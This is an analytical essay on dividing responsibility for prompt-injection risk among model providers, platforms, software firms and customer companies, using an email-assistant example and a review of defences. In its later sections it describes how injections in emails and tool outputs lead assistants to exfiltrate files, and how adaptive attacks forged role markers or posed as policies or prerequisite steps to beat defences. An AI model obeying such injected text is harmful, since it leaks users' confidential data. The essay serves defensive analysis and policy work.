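Other official work since 2023 has moved away from holding a single supplier responsible. *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, from DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, proposed a voluntary code that builds on the Guidelines but sets out separate actions for different parties in the supply chain. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports ten voluntary practices that NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency issued in October 2026. They cover preparing for and responding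 to incidents with agents, which matters most after prevention has failed.

According to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025), Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who led the US programme, left the agency in April 2025, after some 300 companies had signed its pledge. Signatories to CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* promise a good-faith effort over one year, but the pledge isn't legally binding. In a statement published by Cybersecurity Dive, CISA's acting director continued to urge companies not to pass the cost of poorly designed products on to consumers, but added that the agency's approach would "evolve". DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*, reported in November 2026 that Lord and Zabierek had launched their own software safety organisation. Help Net Security observes that CISA's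 August review doesn't address why years of voluntary pledges have underdelivered. Governments have endorsed supplier responsibility in principle for three years, but in documents that suppliers can ignore without penalty.

### What the providers accept as their task

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped to develop the 2023 Guidelines, according to the acknowledgements in the NCSC document. Their involvement did not commit them to following the recommendations, and their later statements and actions have been more limited than what the Guidelines recommend.

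OpenAI goes furthest in describing model training as part of its own defence, but its advice still leaves builders to limit what an agent can do. Google also trains its models for this. Chen and colleagues list Gemini 2.5 Flash, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o, among models trained to rank instructions by priority.

Microsoft wrote its Agent Framework guidance as a supplier of agent software, so the duties it leaves to developers there are weak evidence of what responsibility it would accept for a model it had trained. Anthropic's dispute with OX is also weak evidence about models, because it concerned a flaw in connecting software. But Anthropic controlled the shared part of that software, declined to change it and left the safeguard to the people using it.

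*We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, an April 2026 opinion article in Security Boulevard, gives a harsher account. It says that when the writer's company reported flaws in several AI tools, AI vendors almost universally replied, "It's not our problem." According to the writer, they accepted responsibility for the security of the model itself but not for prompt injection. The article names no vendor, and its author works for a security company.

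If the account is accurate, the vendors' distinction is strange, since it is the model that fails to tell an email from a command. They may have meant that they work on the general flaw but won't treat every successful injection as a separate bug. That position is more defensible, and it concerns their reporting rules. Either way, these companies accept at least part of the task of making models more resistant. But no provider agrees in these statements to take responsibility for what a customer's product does when that resistance fails.

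### Context, refusals and open models

This reluctance is partly justified, because providers can't build every application's rules into a general model. Defenders of provider responsibility can reply that resisting injection mostly doesn't require those rules. The model has to identify who gave an order, and an order from a stranger has no authority whether it concerns an invoice or a merger plan.

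That reply covers an employee who asks only for a summary, but not one who tells the assistant to do whatever her travel agent's email requests, because she has then delegated some of her authority to the travel agent. How much she may delegate depends on company rules that only the firm and the customer company can write. The provider can be expected to supply a model that follows those rules once it has them, but not to invent them.

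Stricter training can also make a model less useful. A model trained to ignore instructions in its data may fail to follow the steps in an attached manual when a user asks it to. Chen and colleagues think any defence involves some trade-off between usefulness and security, and they object to giving everyone the same robust model. A company that only summarises its own published recipes has no attacker to defend against, so it would lose quality without becoming safer. Yet they describe the loss of usefulness from existing training methods as limited, and their main objection is that a builder can't switch the training off.

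Their tokens answer that complaint by leaving the training to the provider and letting builders add the tokens where security matters. But NCSC and its partners want the most secure option to be the default, so under the 2023 Guidelines the tokens would stay on until a builder removed them. The recipe company would need a minute to change a setting. A builder who had never thought about injection would still get the protection, and the argument from scale depends on reaching that builder.

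Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a more serious problem for this view. The publisher can't recall a bad version, force an update, or see attacks on copies that other people run. Someone else may retrain the model for a new purpose and weaken its resistance to attacks without noticing. It would be unreasonable to hold the publisher responsible for changes it could neither prevent nor detect.

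But release also lets other people repair the model. Chen and colleagues trained their tokens for Llama, Falcon and Qwen models that other organisations had published. The claim that only the provider can improve the model is therefore true only of closed models. A builder with the skill and hardware can do part of the provider's work, and should be responsible for any changes it makes to a model. The publisher remains responsible for how the model was trained before release and for what the documentation told people about it.

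### What the software firm could expect from its provider

The provider's first duty for the email assistant would be to train each version of the model to treat whatever the mail tool returns as information, not as instructions to follow. It would also keep testing new versions against old attacks so that an upgrade doesn't undo earlier progress unnoticed.

It would also publish the test results the firm needs: how often injections succeed when they arrive through a tool, how many attempts the testers allowed, whether they adapted their attacks to the defence, and how much the defence reduces ordinary usefulness. A provider that published the 0.24% in Chen and colleagues' results but left out the 48.8% would badly mislead its customers, even though the published figure was true.

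The provider has to warn the firm while the firm can still change its design. It should state that the model may obey an instruction in an email, and that combining access to private files with a way to send data out makes theft possible. A general notice that models make mistakes wouldn't be enough. Since NCSC and its partners extend the duty to the risks that a user's own users accept, the provider should write a warning that the firm can pass on to the customer company.

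Finally, the provider would turn on its protections by default and explain what a builder gives up by removing them. If the provider also supplies the software that runs the agent, that software would ask for approval before sending mail outside the firm, unless the firm chose otherwise. The Australian Signals Directorate's text would also forbid charging extra for such protections, comparing them to the seatbelts included in every new car.

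## The view that responsibility should be divided by layer

The software firm can't retrain the model, and the model provider can't choose which folders the assistant may open. Anyone who accepts that both parties have duties can therefore divide responsibility by layer, giving each task to whoever runs the part of the system where it has to be done. Supporters borrow this idea from cloud computing, where providers and customers already divide security this way.

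### How the division works in the cloud

Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the provider is responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer for security "in" the cloud. AWS protects the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software that lets many customers share one machine. Customers protect their data and whatever they run on top.

How much that includes depends on what the customer rents. NSA's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024), a guide from the US National Security Agency, describes three kinds of service:

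- **Infrastructure as a service.** The customer rents virtual servers, storage and networks. It maintains the operating system, sets the network rules and secures its applications.
- **Platform as a service.** The provider also maintains the operating system and the platform software. The customer secures its own code and configures the service.
- **Software as a service.** The customer buys a finished product, such as email. The provider secures the application too, and the customer mainly sets it up and decides who gets access.

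With all three, customers typically remain responsible for their data, their accounts and the devices they connect with.

AWS uses the term "shared controls" for tasks that both it and its customers must do, with each responsible only for its own layer. One example is patching, which means installing fixes for known flaws. AWS patches its infrastructure, while customers patch the operating systems and applications they run on it.

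The NSA warns that customers often assume the provider protects more than it does. Cloud platforms "do what they're told", and nobody at the provider checks whether an instruction was wise. The provider also has no duty to detect an intruder who exploits a customer's mistake. Customers usually can't test the provider's infrastructure and have to rely on outside auditors.

### Early versions for AI

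In *Generative AI*, a blog post for the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry association), Manral (2023) applied the three kinds of service to language models. A builder that rents only infrastructure chooses and hosts its own model and is responsible for all prompt filtering. On a platform such as Azure OpenAI, the provider secures the model and its training data and may supply some prompt controls, while the builder handles the rest.

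Manral's treatment of finished software is harder to follow. He makes the provider responsible for the model but leaves application security and "a lot of the prompt filtering" to the "AI Service User". He defines that user as whoever builds applications on AI services, yet his examples include Microsoft 365, which most companies buy ready-made. A company that bought the email assistant could hardly filter text inside a product whose workings it can't see.

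Microsoft instead divides an AI system into a platform that runs the model, an application built on it, and the way people use that application. Whoever performs the tasks in a layer is generally responsible for its security. Microsoft wants one safety system at the platform to filter harmful instructions, and another in the application to inspect the prompt's contents and the traffic with plugins and data sources. In the email example, the application's safety system would examine the stranger's message.

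On its general cloud page, Microsoft makes customers accountable for "mitigating prompt injection risks", without distinguishing between those who build an application and those who buy one. That is reasonable for a firm that builds its own assistant on Azure, but much less so for one that buys a Copilot product, since Microsoft then runs both the platform and the application. Microsoft also advises companies to start with finished products like Copilot because these leave the customer the least to secure. Microsoft profits from that advice, but it follows from the layered view that a customer who buys more of the system ready-made should have less of it to defend.

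The April 2026 article in Security Boulevard also calls for a shared responsibility model for AI. Its author's security company, which says vendors rejected its reports, has an interest in a wider definition of vendors' responsibilities. The proposed model treats copilots as platforms, so customers must vet extensions and manage integrations, but Microsoft classes its Copilots as finished software. The same customer could therefore have different duties under the two models, although both are presented as following the one used for cloud computing.

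### The Coalition for Secure AI's framework

The most detailed attempt to settle such questions is the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), which the coalition's governing board approved in May. The coalition is an industry project, and its announcement lists Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM among the contributors (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026). The announcement adds that the framework doesn't necessarily represent the views of all members, so helping to write it doesn't commit a company to accepting the duties in it.

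The coalition wants to end a familiar argument. After an incident, the model provider blames the way the customer configured the system, the cloud provider points to the customer, and the application team cites the limits of the model. Its remedy is to divide the system into five layers and give every component an owner before anything goes wrong:

1. **AI business and usage:** the rules an organisation sets for using AI, including compliance with the regulations of its industry.
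2. **AI information:** the data that trains the model and the data the application can reach.
3. **AI application:** the product itself, with its tools and its connections to data.
4. **AI platform:** the services that host and run the model.
5. **AI model provider:** the training, testing and documentation of the model.

Older cloud responsibility models had no separate layer for the model provider. The coalition adds one, which makes a named party accountable for the model's susceptibility to injection. AWS's Bedrock documentation doesn't assign that accountability to a named party.

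The coalition also defines eight roles. Application developers, model providers and users correspond to parties in the email example. The coalition splits what this discussion calls the platform provider into three roles, which supply computing infrastructure, run the model, and supply the software in which agents plan and call tools. A governance role covers the people who set an organisation's rules and decide how much risk is acceptable. The last role, the data provider, covers businesses that supply datasets, such as data marketplaces, and doesn't sensibly apply to a stranger who sends an email.

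The central rule is that each component and activity should have exactly one accountable party. Other parties may do or support the work, as the firm's contractor does by testing the assistant.

One of the framework's tables assigns responsibility for the text that enters a model. Each cell names the party that the Coalition for Secure AI describes as responsible for the "state" of that input.

| Type of prompt | Rented infrastructure | Platform | Finished software |
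|---|---|---|---|
| User input | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| System prompt | Customer | Customer | Application developer |
| Retrieved documents | Customer | Shared | Application developer |
| Prompts for planning, calling tools and coordinating steps | Customer | Supplier of the agent platform | Application developer |
| Built-in safety prompts | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

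The table shows that no single party is responsible for the prompt in every case. A firm that writes a system prompt on a rented platform is responsible for that prompt as the platform's customer. When it sells the finished product, it is still responsible for the system prompt, but as the application developer, and the company that bought the product is responsible only for what its staff enter.

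Each assignment of responsibility also requires evidence, which may be a policy, a technical document, a log, a test result or an outside certificate. A model provider should supply at least a model card (a description of the model and its known limits), documents on its training data, bias evaluations, the results of tests in which people played the attacker, and an inventory of software components. A cloud provider should supply an outside audit of its controls, a summary of its penetration tests and its commitments for responding to incidents.

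The coalition grades an agent's independence from 0 to 5 and requires more evidence at higher levels. An assistant that asks for approval before it sends anything is at level 2. Its operator has to show that the approval step works and test every quarter that a person can override the assistant. An assistant that sends mail by itself and involves a person only in exceptional cases is at level 4, which requires a test of the off switch every month or after each deployment.

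This is more demanding than a promise to take security seriously. But the coalition says the evidence shows that accountability "has been assigned", and much of that evidence would exist whether or not the defences worked. A provider could supply every document on the minimum list without stating how often its model follows instructions that arrive through a mail tool.

### The email assistant, task by task

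The software firm in the example is a platform customer when it rents the model through a cloud service and a supplier of finished software when it sells the assistant. The table below applies the framework to both supplier-customer relationships. The tasks are worded to fit the example, and the evidence comes from the coalition's lists.

| Task | Accountable party | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model resist injected text and document its remaining weakness | Model provider | Model card, results of attack tests |
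| Keep each customer's data and processes apart | Platform provider | Outside audit, summary of penetration tests |
| Supply agent software in which approvals and overrides work | Platform provider | Documents on agent behaviour and overrides |
| Limit the files the assistant can retrieve and the tools it can call | Software firm | Design documents, safety tests |
| Handle hostile text in incoming email | Software firm towards its customer; "Shared" between the firm and the platform provider | No specific item; safety tests come closest |
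| Ask the employee before sending mail | Software firm | Tests of the approval step, logs of the assistant's actions |
| Classify files and decide which ones the assistant may reach | Customer company | AI policy, risk register |
| Train staff and maintain a plan for incidents | Customer company | Training records, audit reports |

The customer company could take this table into a sales meeting and ask for the evidence in each row. If the firm can't produce the tests of its approval step, the company learns this before it connects any mailbox. The table is more useful to a buyer than AWS's statement that preventing injection "lies with the customer", which gives the buyer nothing to ask for.

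I had to choose some of the assignments myself because the framework isn't consistent. For safety controls around tools, the coalition gives "primary responsibility" to the supplier of the agent software and a supporting role to the application developer. Elsewhere it makes the developer accountable for plugins and data connections. I made the software firm responsible for setting limits on tools, because the right limits depend on what its product is for. The supplier of the agent software can still be responsible for whether those limits work once the firm has set them.

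### Four accountable parties for one theft

The coalition works through its own example of a prompt injection, in which an attacker gets past the safeguards of a customer-facing chatbot and obtains personal data from a connected database. It holds the model provider accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting it, and the platform provider for isolating customers from one another. The application developer is accountable for the safeguards and the limits on data access. The deploying organisation is accountable for classifying the data, defining what the chatbot could access and maintaining incident procedures.

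A critic could object that the one-party rule was supposed to prevent having four accountable parties. The Coalition for Secure AI's best answer is that the rule assigns one party to each component, and this incident involves several components. Investigators can check each control separately, and each owner can start repairs without waiting for the others to admit fault. The coalition says the question changes from who was at fault to which layer's controls failed and who owns the fix.

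I find that answer convincing for repairs. It works less well when every party has done its job and the attack still succeeds. In the chatbot case, a member of the public had no legitimate reason to read other people's data, so proper access limits would have prevented the whole loss. The email assistant, however, has to open confidential files because the employee is entitled to them. The model provider might have trained its model as well as anyone knows how and published an honest warning, the firm might have added an approval step, and the employee might have clicked "yes" on a message that looked routine. The file would still be stolen, without any obvious failure in the four parties' controls.

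The framework implies that the customer company owns the residual risk in that case. Its governance role includes setting acceptable levels of risk, so it accepts whatever is left when it decides to use the assistant. This is defensible if the company knew how large the risk was, so the weakness in the evidence matters here too. A company can't sensibly accept a risk that its suppliers have described only in words.

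The Coalition for Secure AI also departs from its own rule. In its summary of evidence, it names two accountable parties for each of the information, application and platform layers. This is defensible because a layer contains many components, and the two parties may own different ones. That defence doesn't work for highly independent agents. The application developer is accountable for the agent's behaviour at levels 2 and 3, but at levels 4 and 5 the supplier of the agent platform assumes "shared accountability" with the developer for the same behaviour.

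Under this rule, a firm that removes the email assistant's approval step moves its product from level 2 to level 4 and shares the blame with a second party, even though the firm made the product more dangerous. The coalition could reasonably reply that an agent without supervision depends more on the platform's limits, so the platform's supplier should answer for more. But it could keep its rule by making the supplier accountable for enforcing limits and the firm accountable for choosing them, including the choice to remove the approval step.

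### Who answers for the stranger's email

The "Shared" cell in the prompt table matters because retrieved documents are one of the main routes for indirect injection. On a rented platform, the component that an outsider can most easily poison has no single owner under the framework.

One possible reply is that the framework uses "shared" to mean that both parties have defined, complementary obligations, much like AWS's example of patching. The platform provider could scan every document for signs of an attack, and the software firm could decide which documents enter the prompt and what the assistant can do after reading them.

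That would be a good division, but the coalition hasn't written it down. It refers readers to the eight roles for the details, and there "input validation" is a duty of both the application developer and the party that runs the model. Each could assume that the other was checking the emails, so the software firm and its platform provider would have to settle in their contract who scans what, and at which point.

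An email may not even belong in that row, because the table has no row for material that a tool returns. The stranger's message could count as a retrieved document, which would make the software firm responsible for it in a finished product. It could also count as user input, since the user input row covers raw data as well as questions, and that would make the customer company responsible. The first reading is better, because the employee never chose the message and the firm built the software that fetched it. A row for tool results would remove the doubt.

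The coalition also doesn't settle who handles an actual incident. It suggests giving the framework to a language model as an instruction, and supplies a sample prompt for working out who owns detection, containment and removal after a chatbot injection. The model may produce a useful first draft, but a company can rely on the answer during an incident only if people have agreed on it beforehand.

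### Duties without consequences

The Coalition for Secure AI says its framework "does not define consequences for accountability failures" and leaves those to regulation, contracts and each organisation's own policies. A model provider that never publishes its test results therefore breaks no rule the coalition can enforce.

A voluntary industry project has no power to fine anyone, so it would be unfair to expect much more from it. The framework does define duties, which a contract must do before it can attach penalties to them. The coalition expects organisations to write the assignments of responsibility into their vendor contracts during the first month of a 90-day implementation phase.

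A large bank may be able to do this. The software firm in the example probably rents its model on the same standard terms as thousands of others, and it has little power to make the provider sign its table. Its own customers may demand guarantees about injection that it can't obtain from the provider. The framework reveals this gap, but the firm still has to choose between accepting it and finding another provider.

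### What the cloud record shows

Cloud customers have had years to learn which settings are theirs, and some have still got them wrong on a large scale.

In 2021, the security company UpGuard found that organisations using Microsoft Power Apps, a tool for building simple applications and websites, had left personal data open to the public. UpGuard's *By Design* (2021) reports that the company notified 47 organisations, with 38 million exposed records between them, including social security numbers and COVID-19 contact-tracing data. According to SiliconANGLE's *Misconfigured Microsoft Power Apps applications found to expose 38M records* (2021), the operators hadn't enabled a key security setting, and until August 2021 the default settings let anyone read the data without a password.

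UpGuard reported the problem to Microsoft on 24 June, and Microsoft closed the case five days later because the behaviour was "by design", according to ITPro's *Microsoft Power Apps misconfiguration exposes 38 million records*. Under a division by layer, this was correct because the platform had worked as its customers had configured it. Microsoft later released a tool for checking the setting and planned to enforce the permissions by default. A representative told Jercich, in *Cybersecurity company flags Microsoft Power Apps data leak of 38M records*, that only a small subset of customers had configured their portals this way. Microsoft was itself among the organisations with exposed data, so explaining the customer's duties better would probably not have been enough.

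The attacks on customers of Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data, followed a similar course. From April 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to enter the accounts of more than 100 customers. Snowflake and the security firm Mandiant notified roughly 165 customers that they might have been exposed, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The affected accounts lacked multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password, and had no rules limiting access to trusted locations. Mandiant found no breach of Snowflake's own systems and traced every incident it handled to customers' credentials, according to SecurityWeek.

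Snowflake could therefore say that its layer had not failed, but it still changed its product. Dark Reading reports that multifactor authentication became the default for people using accounts created from October 2024. For older accounts, Snowflake planned to block password-only sign-in by November 2025. Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* gives a final deadline of October 2026, two and a half years after the attacks began. Snowflake had extended it from August after customers complained that the timetable was too complex. Tighter defaults cause disruption. Keboola's *Action Required*, a notice from a company whose service uses Snowflake, warns that older workspaces that still rely on passwords will stop working.

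AWS was also slow to make an available protection the default. It introduced an option to block public access to stored files in 2018 but didn't make it standard for all new storage areas until April 2023, according to AWS's *Heads-Up*.

Regulators can hold the customer responsible for a breach of data stored in the cloud. In the 2019 breach of the bank Capital One, an intruder exploited a misconfigured firewall and reached data on about 106 million people in the US and Canada. AWS, which hosted the data, distanced itself from responsibility for the flaw, CIO Dive reported. A US banking regulator fined the bank $80 million. It found that Capital One had failed to establish effective risk management when it moved to the cloud, according to Fortune (2020).

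These cases support the layered view as a way to find out what failed, but they give much less support to the idea that customers will do their part once their responsibilities are written down. In both the Power Apps and Snowflake cases, the provider could reach every customer by changing a default, but acted only after many of them had been exposed. None of these reports measures how many breaches the new defaults prevented, though a thief with only a stolen password probably could not enter an account that requires a second proof of identity.

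Prompt injection is a harder case because no setting available to a builder stops a model from following a stranger's instructions, whereas the cloud customers could have closed the hole by changing a setting. The closest equivalents limit the damage, such as the approval step for tool calls that Microsoft's Agent Framework leaves off by default. Judging by Power Apps and Snowflake, some developers will never turn it on, and only the framework's supplier can change the default for all of them.

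## How well defences in the model and in the application work

No complete fix for prompt injection is available, so existing defences only reduce the risk. Model-level defences make the model less likely to follow an attacker's instructions, while application-level defences limit what it can do if it follows them. The model provider builds most of the first kind and the software firm most of the second, so what it is fair to ask of each depends on how well those defences work. Researchers usually measure this by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal.

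### Teaching a model whose instructions count

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposed the kind of instruction ranking that providers now train into their models. It compares a language model without such a ranking to an operating system that runs every program with full control of the machine, whereas real operating systems rank programs by privilege.

A model has to learn this ranking from examples. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the 2024 team generated artificial conflicts between instructions at three levels of privilege and trained GPT-3.5 on them, first by showing it the right answers and then by rewarding answers that people preferred. The 2026 paper extends the ranking to five levels and makes the training penalty depend on how serious a violation is.

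This training only helps if the software around the model labels text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to trust privileged roles gives more influence to any text with a privileged tag, even if the text was tagged by mistake. An attack called ChatInject exploits this by forging role markers inside a tool's output. The provider's training can therefore help an attacker if the firm or its platform labels a stranger's email with a privileged role.

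A builder can apply spotlighting without retraining the model. In the simplest version described in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), the application puts a symbol before and after the outside document, and the system prompt includes an instruction never to obey anything between the symbols. A stronger version, datamarking, repeats a special token throughout the document so that every passage is marked.

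Google tested a defence on Gemini that inserted a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) concludes that it worked mainly by breaking the attack's trigger words into unfamiliar tokens. This is discouraging because it suggests that the markers garbled the attack more than they led the model to treat the email as untrusted, and an attacker can choose other words.

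### Preference training and DefensiveTokens

*SecAlign* (2024) changes the model itself. Its training examples start with an ordinary instruction and some data. In one example, the instruction asks for a Python function that solves the problem in the data, which is to determine whether a number is prime. *SecAlign* then adds a stray question to the data, asking whether dinosaurs exist. Each poisoned input comes with a good answer, here the function, and a bad one, here a discussion of dinosaurs.

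The team used direct preference optimisation, a standard training method that minimises

−log σ( β log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

Here x is the poisoned input, y₊ is the good answer and y₋ is the bad one. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before training began. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The expression shrinks as the model moves probability from the dinosaur answer to the Python function. Training on good answers alone would not directly lower the probability of the bad answer.

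A program can make the examples by joining strings, so nobody has to write or grade them by hand. *May I have your Attention?* (2025), which sets out to break defences of this type, reports that SecAlign originally cut the success rate of both hand-written and computer-optimised attacks to about 0%.

Chen and colleagues designed DefensiveTokens, which a provider supplies and a builder can switch on. In most cases, the tokens protect about as well as retraining the whole model. Hand-written injections had average success rates of 0.20% to 0.51% against models with ordinary defensive training, and the rate with the tokens fell within that range. Three methods that builders could apply without a provider's help let through more than 11%. In a test with an agent that calls tools, the tokens cut the injections' success rate fivefold, while the best of the other methods cut it only twofold.

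### Attackers who adapt

Most of these figures come from static tests, in which researchers try a fixed list of attacks, often written before the defence existed. A real attacker can look at the defence and write a new attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested defences against attacks adapted to them. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all have a commercial interest in believing that model-level defences work.

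The researchers took twelve published defences and, for each one, chose the attack they thought most likely to beat it. All the attacks repeated the same steps of proposing candidate texts, scoring how close each came to success, and using the best to propose better ones. Sometimes a program did this using the model's gradients. In other tests, a second language model wrote the candidates, either improving through reinforcement learning or mutating earlier attempts. The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences.

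Two of the twelve defences target jailbreaks, and attacks succeeded against both at least 96% of the time. The other ten target prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by its source | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples with injections | Success in every case tested |
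| MetaSecAlign | Applies preference training, as SecAlign does | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

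The defences had done far better in the static tests, where spotlighting and sandwiching let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's standard attacks and MetaSecAlign's developers reported 2%. The successful attack texts were often quite ordinary. One got past sandwiching by presenting the malicious task as a step the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Another fooled a detector by posing as a company policy on rescheduling meetings. A filter that blocked text like that would also block a lot of real office email.

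On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in every case.

These rates don't predict how often a stranger's email would work. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it would be, so they used plenty of computing power. When attacking detectors, they also used the detector's confidence score, which a stranger would never see. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

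Optimised attacks had almost never succeeded against SecAlign. But *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later attack designed around the models' architecture succeeded up to 85–95% of the time against StruQ, SecAlign and a successor.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against a more realistic attacker, who doesn't know which defence is running and sees only whether each attempt succeeds. A language model analyses the earlier attempts, infers likely reasons they failed and writes a new one, repeating this for six rounds. PIGuard had stopped every static attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, but after six rounds 28.0% of attacks got through, compared with 4.6% on the more resistant Gemini 2.5 Flash. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the static attack worked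 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so a filter tested that way on this model would have appeared to work very well even if it did nothing.

Ma and colleagues also found that vague requests are the most dangerous. Static attacks on the undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user let outside text determine the action, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. They succeeded 63.9% and 43.3% of the time for the two more specific kinds of request. An employee who asks an assistant to summarise her mail is therefore safer than one who asks it to handle her mail. A software firm can reduce this risk by designing its product to encourage specific requests.

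### What the 2026 system cards report

Providers publish their own test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Attacks succeed much less often in these tests than in the academic ones, but different people ran the two sets of tests and did not try equally hard to break the defences.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, includes results from its own prompt injection tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the main figures. Attackers beat Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15, down from 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, they beat Meta's Muse Spark 16.5% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time.

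TechFeed reports that Anthropic developed the benchmark with the security firm Gray Swan and with government institutes in the UK and the US, and that it contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The outside partners make the comparison more credible, though it still appeared in a document from Anthropic, whose model did best. A tenfold difference between models also matters to the software firm, because it can choose which model to rent.

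The card's result for web browsing is even better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what users will meet, zero successes would be statistically compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of scenarios.

How well a model resists prompt injection in one setting is a poor guide to how well it will in another. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, released in February, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards. Results for Opus 4.8 also varied widely. VentureBeat reports that in coding, Gray Swan's adaptive tool succeeded in 7.03% of attempts,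 which the safeguards reduced to 2.09%, while attacks on the browser succeeded considerably more often.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) contains the newest figures. OpenAI ran the main tests itself, using an automated attacker called GPT-Red. The share of indirect injections that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so 0.21% succeeded. The model resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override higher-ranking instructions. OpenAI also trained Astra against similar attacks, using the GPT-Red approach. The tests that Gray Swan ran for OpenAI are therefore the better check.

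TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also found a gap between direct and indirect attacks in the results for GPT-5.6, with attacks typed into the chat rarely working and attacks arriving through tools succeeding more often. For the email assistant, the figure to ask for is the success rate of attacks that arrive through tools.

Google has disclosed less. Its card for Gemini 3 gave no absolute attack success rates, according to VentureBeat, so a firm that wanted to rent the model couldn't have judged its resistance from the card. The available figure comes from Gray Swan's benchmark, on which attacks against Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 succeeded as much as 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

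### From one attempt to many

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk, not a solved problem. The reason is that an attacker can keep trying, as with the 20 emails sent to a model that resists 90% of attempts. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

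1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1% and 100 attempts, this comes to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Real attempts aren't independent, and the system cards show how far they depart from independence. The last column below applies the formula to the measured rate for a single attempt.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
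| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts every time, probably because some scenarios are easy to attack and others nearly impossible. Repeated attempts soon succeed in the easy ones, and further attempts add little. The formula therefore overestimates the success of an attacker who keeps trying similar emails on one well-protected assistant, but it can underestimate the success of one who learns from each failure.

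An attacker who doesn't care which company he robs can send the same email to AI assistants at 10,000 companies. If each assistant has a 0.2% chance of obeying, he can expect 20 successes, whether or not the attempts are independent. Few attackers will write emails as effective as those in a benchmark, but they only need to copy one that works. A single company may tolerate a 0.2% risk, but a provider whose model reads mail at all 10,000 can expect about 20 of its customers to fall victim to each such attack.

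### Lowering the model's privileges

Application-level defences assume that one of those emails will succeed. The NCSC advises cutting a model's privileges when it reads a stranger's text. Kenneth Biba's 1977 model of computer security formalised an earlier version of this idea, and Narisetty and colleagues apply Biba's model to agents. In that model, every piece of data has an integrity level. A program that reads low-integrity data drops to that level, and it can't authorise anything above its own level.

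In the email example, the assistant starts at the employee's level. The mail tool returns the stranger's message with a low label, and the software lowers the assistant's level to match. Sending a confidential file requires a high level, so the software refuses the call, however persuasive the email was. Microsoft's FIDES uses labels like these.

The labels have to be right, though. If the employee pastes a stranger's text into her own request, the software will treat it as hers. Narisetty and colleagues warn that FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgot to label it.

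Progent, another system, checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a set of rules. Its developers reported that it cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as banking and office work. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small open model. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they wrote to deceive Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

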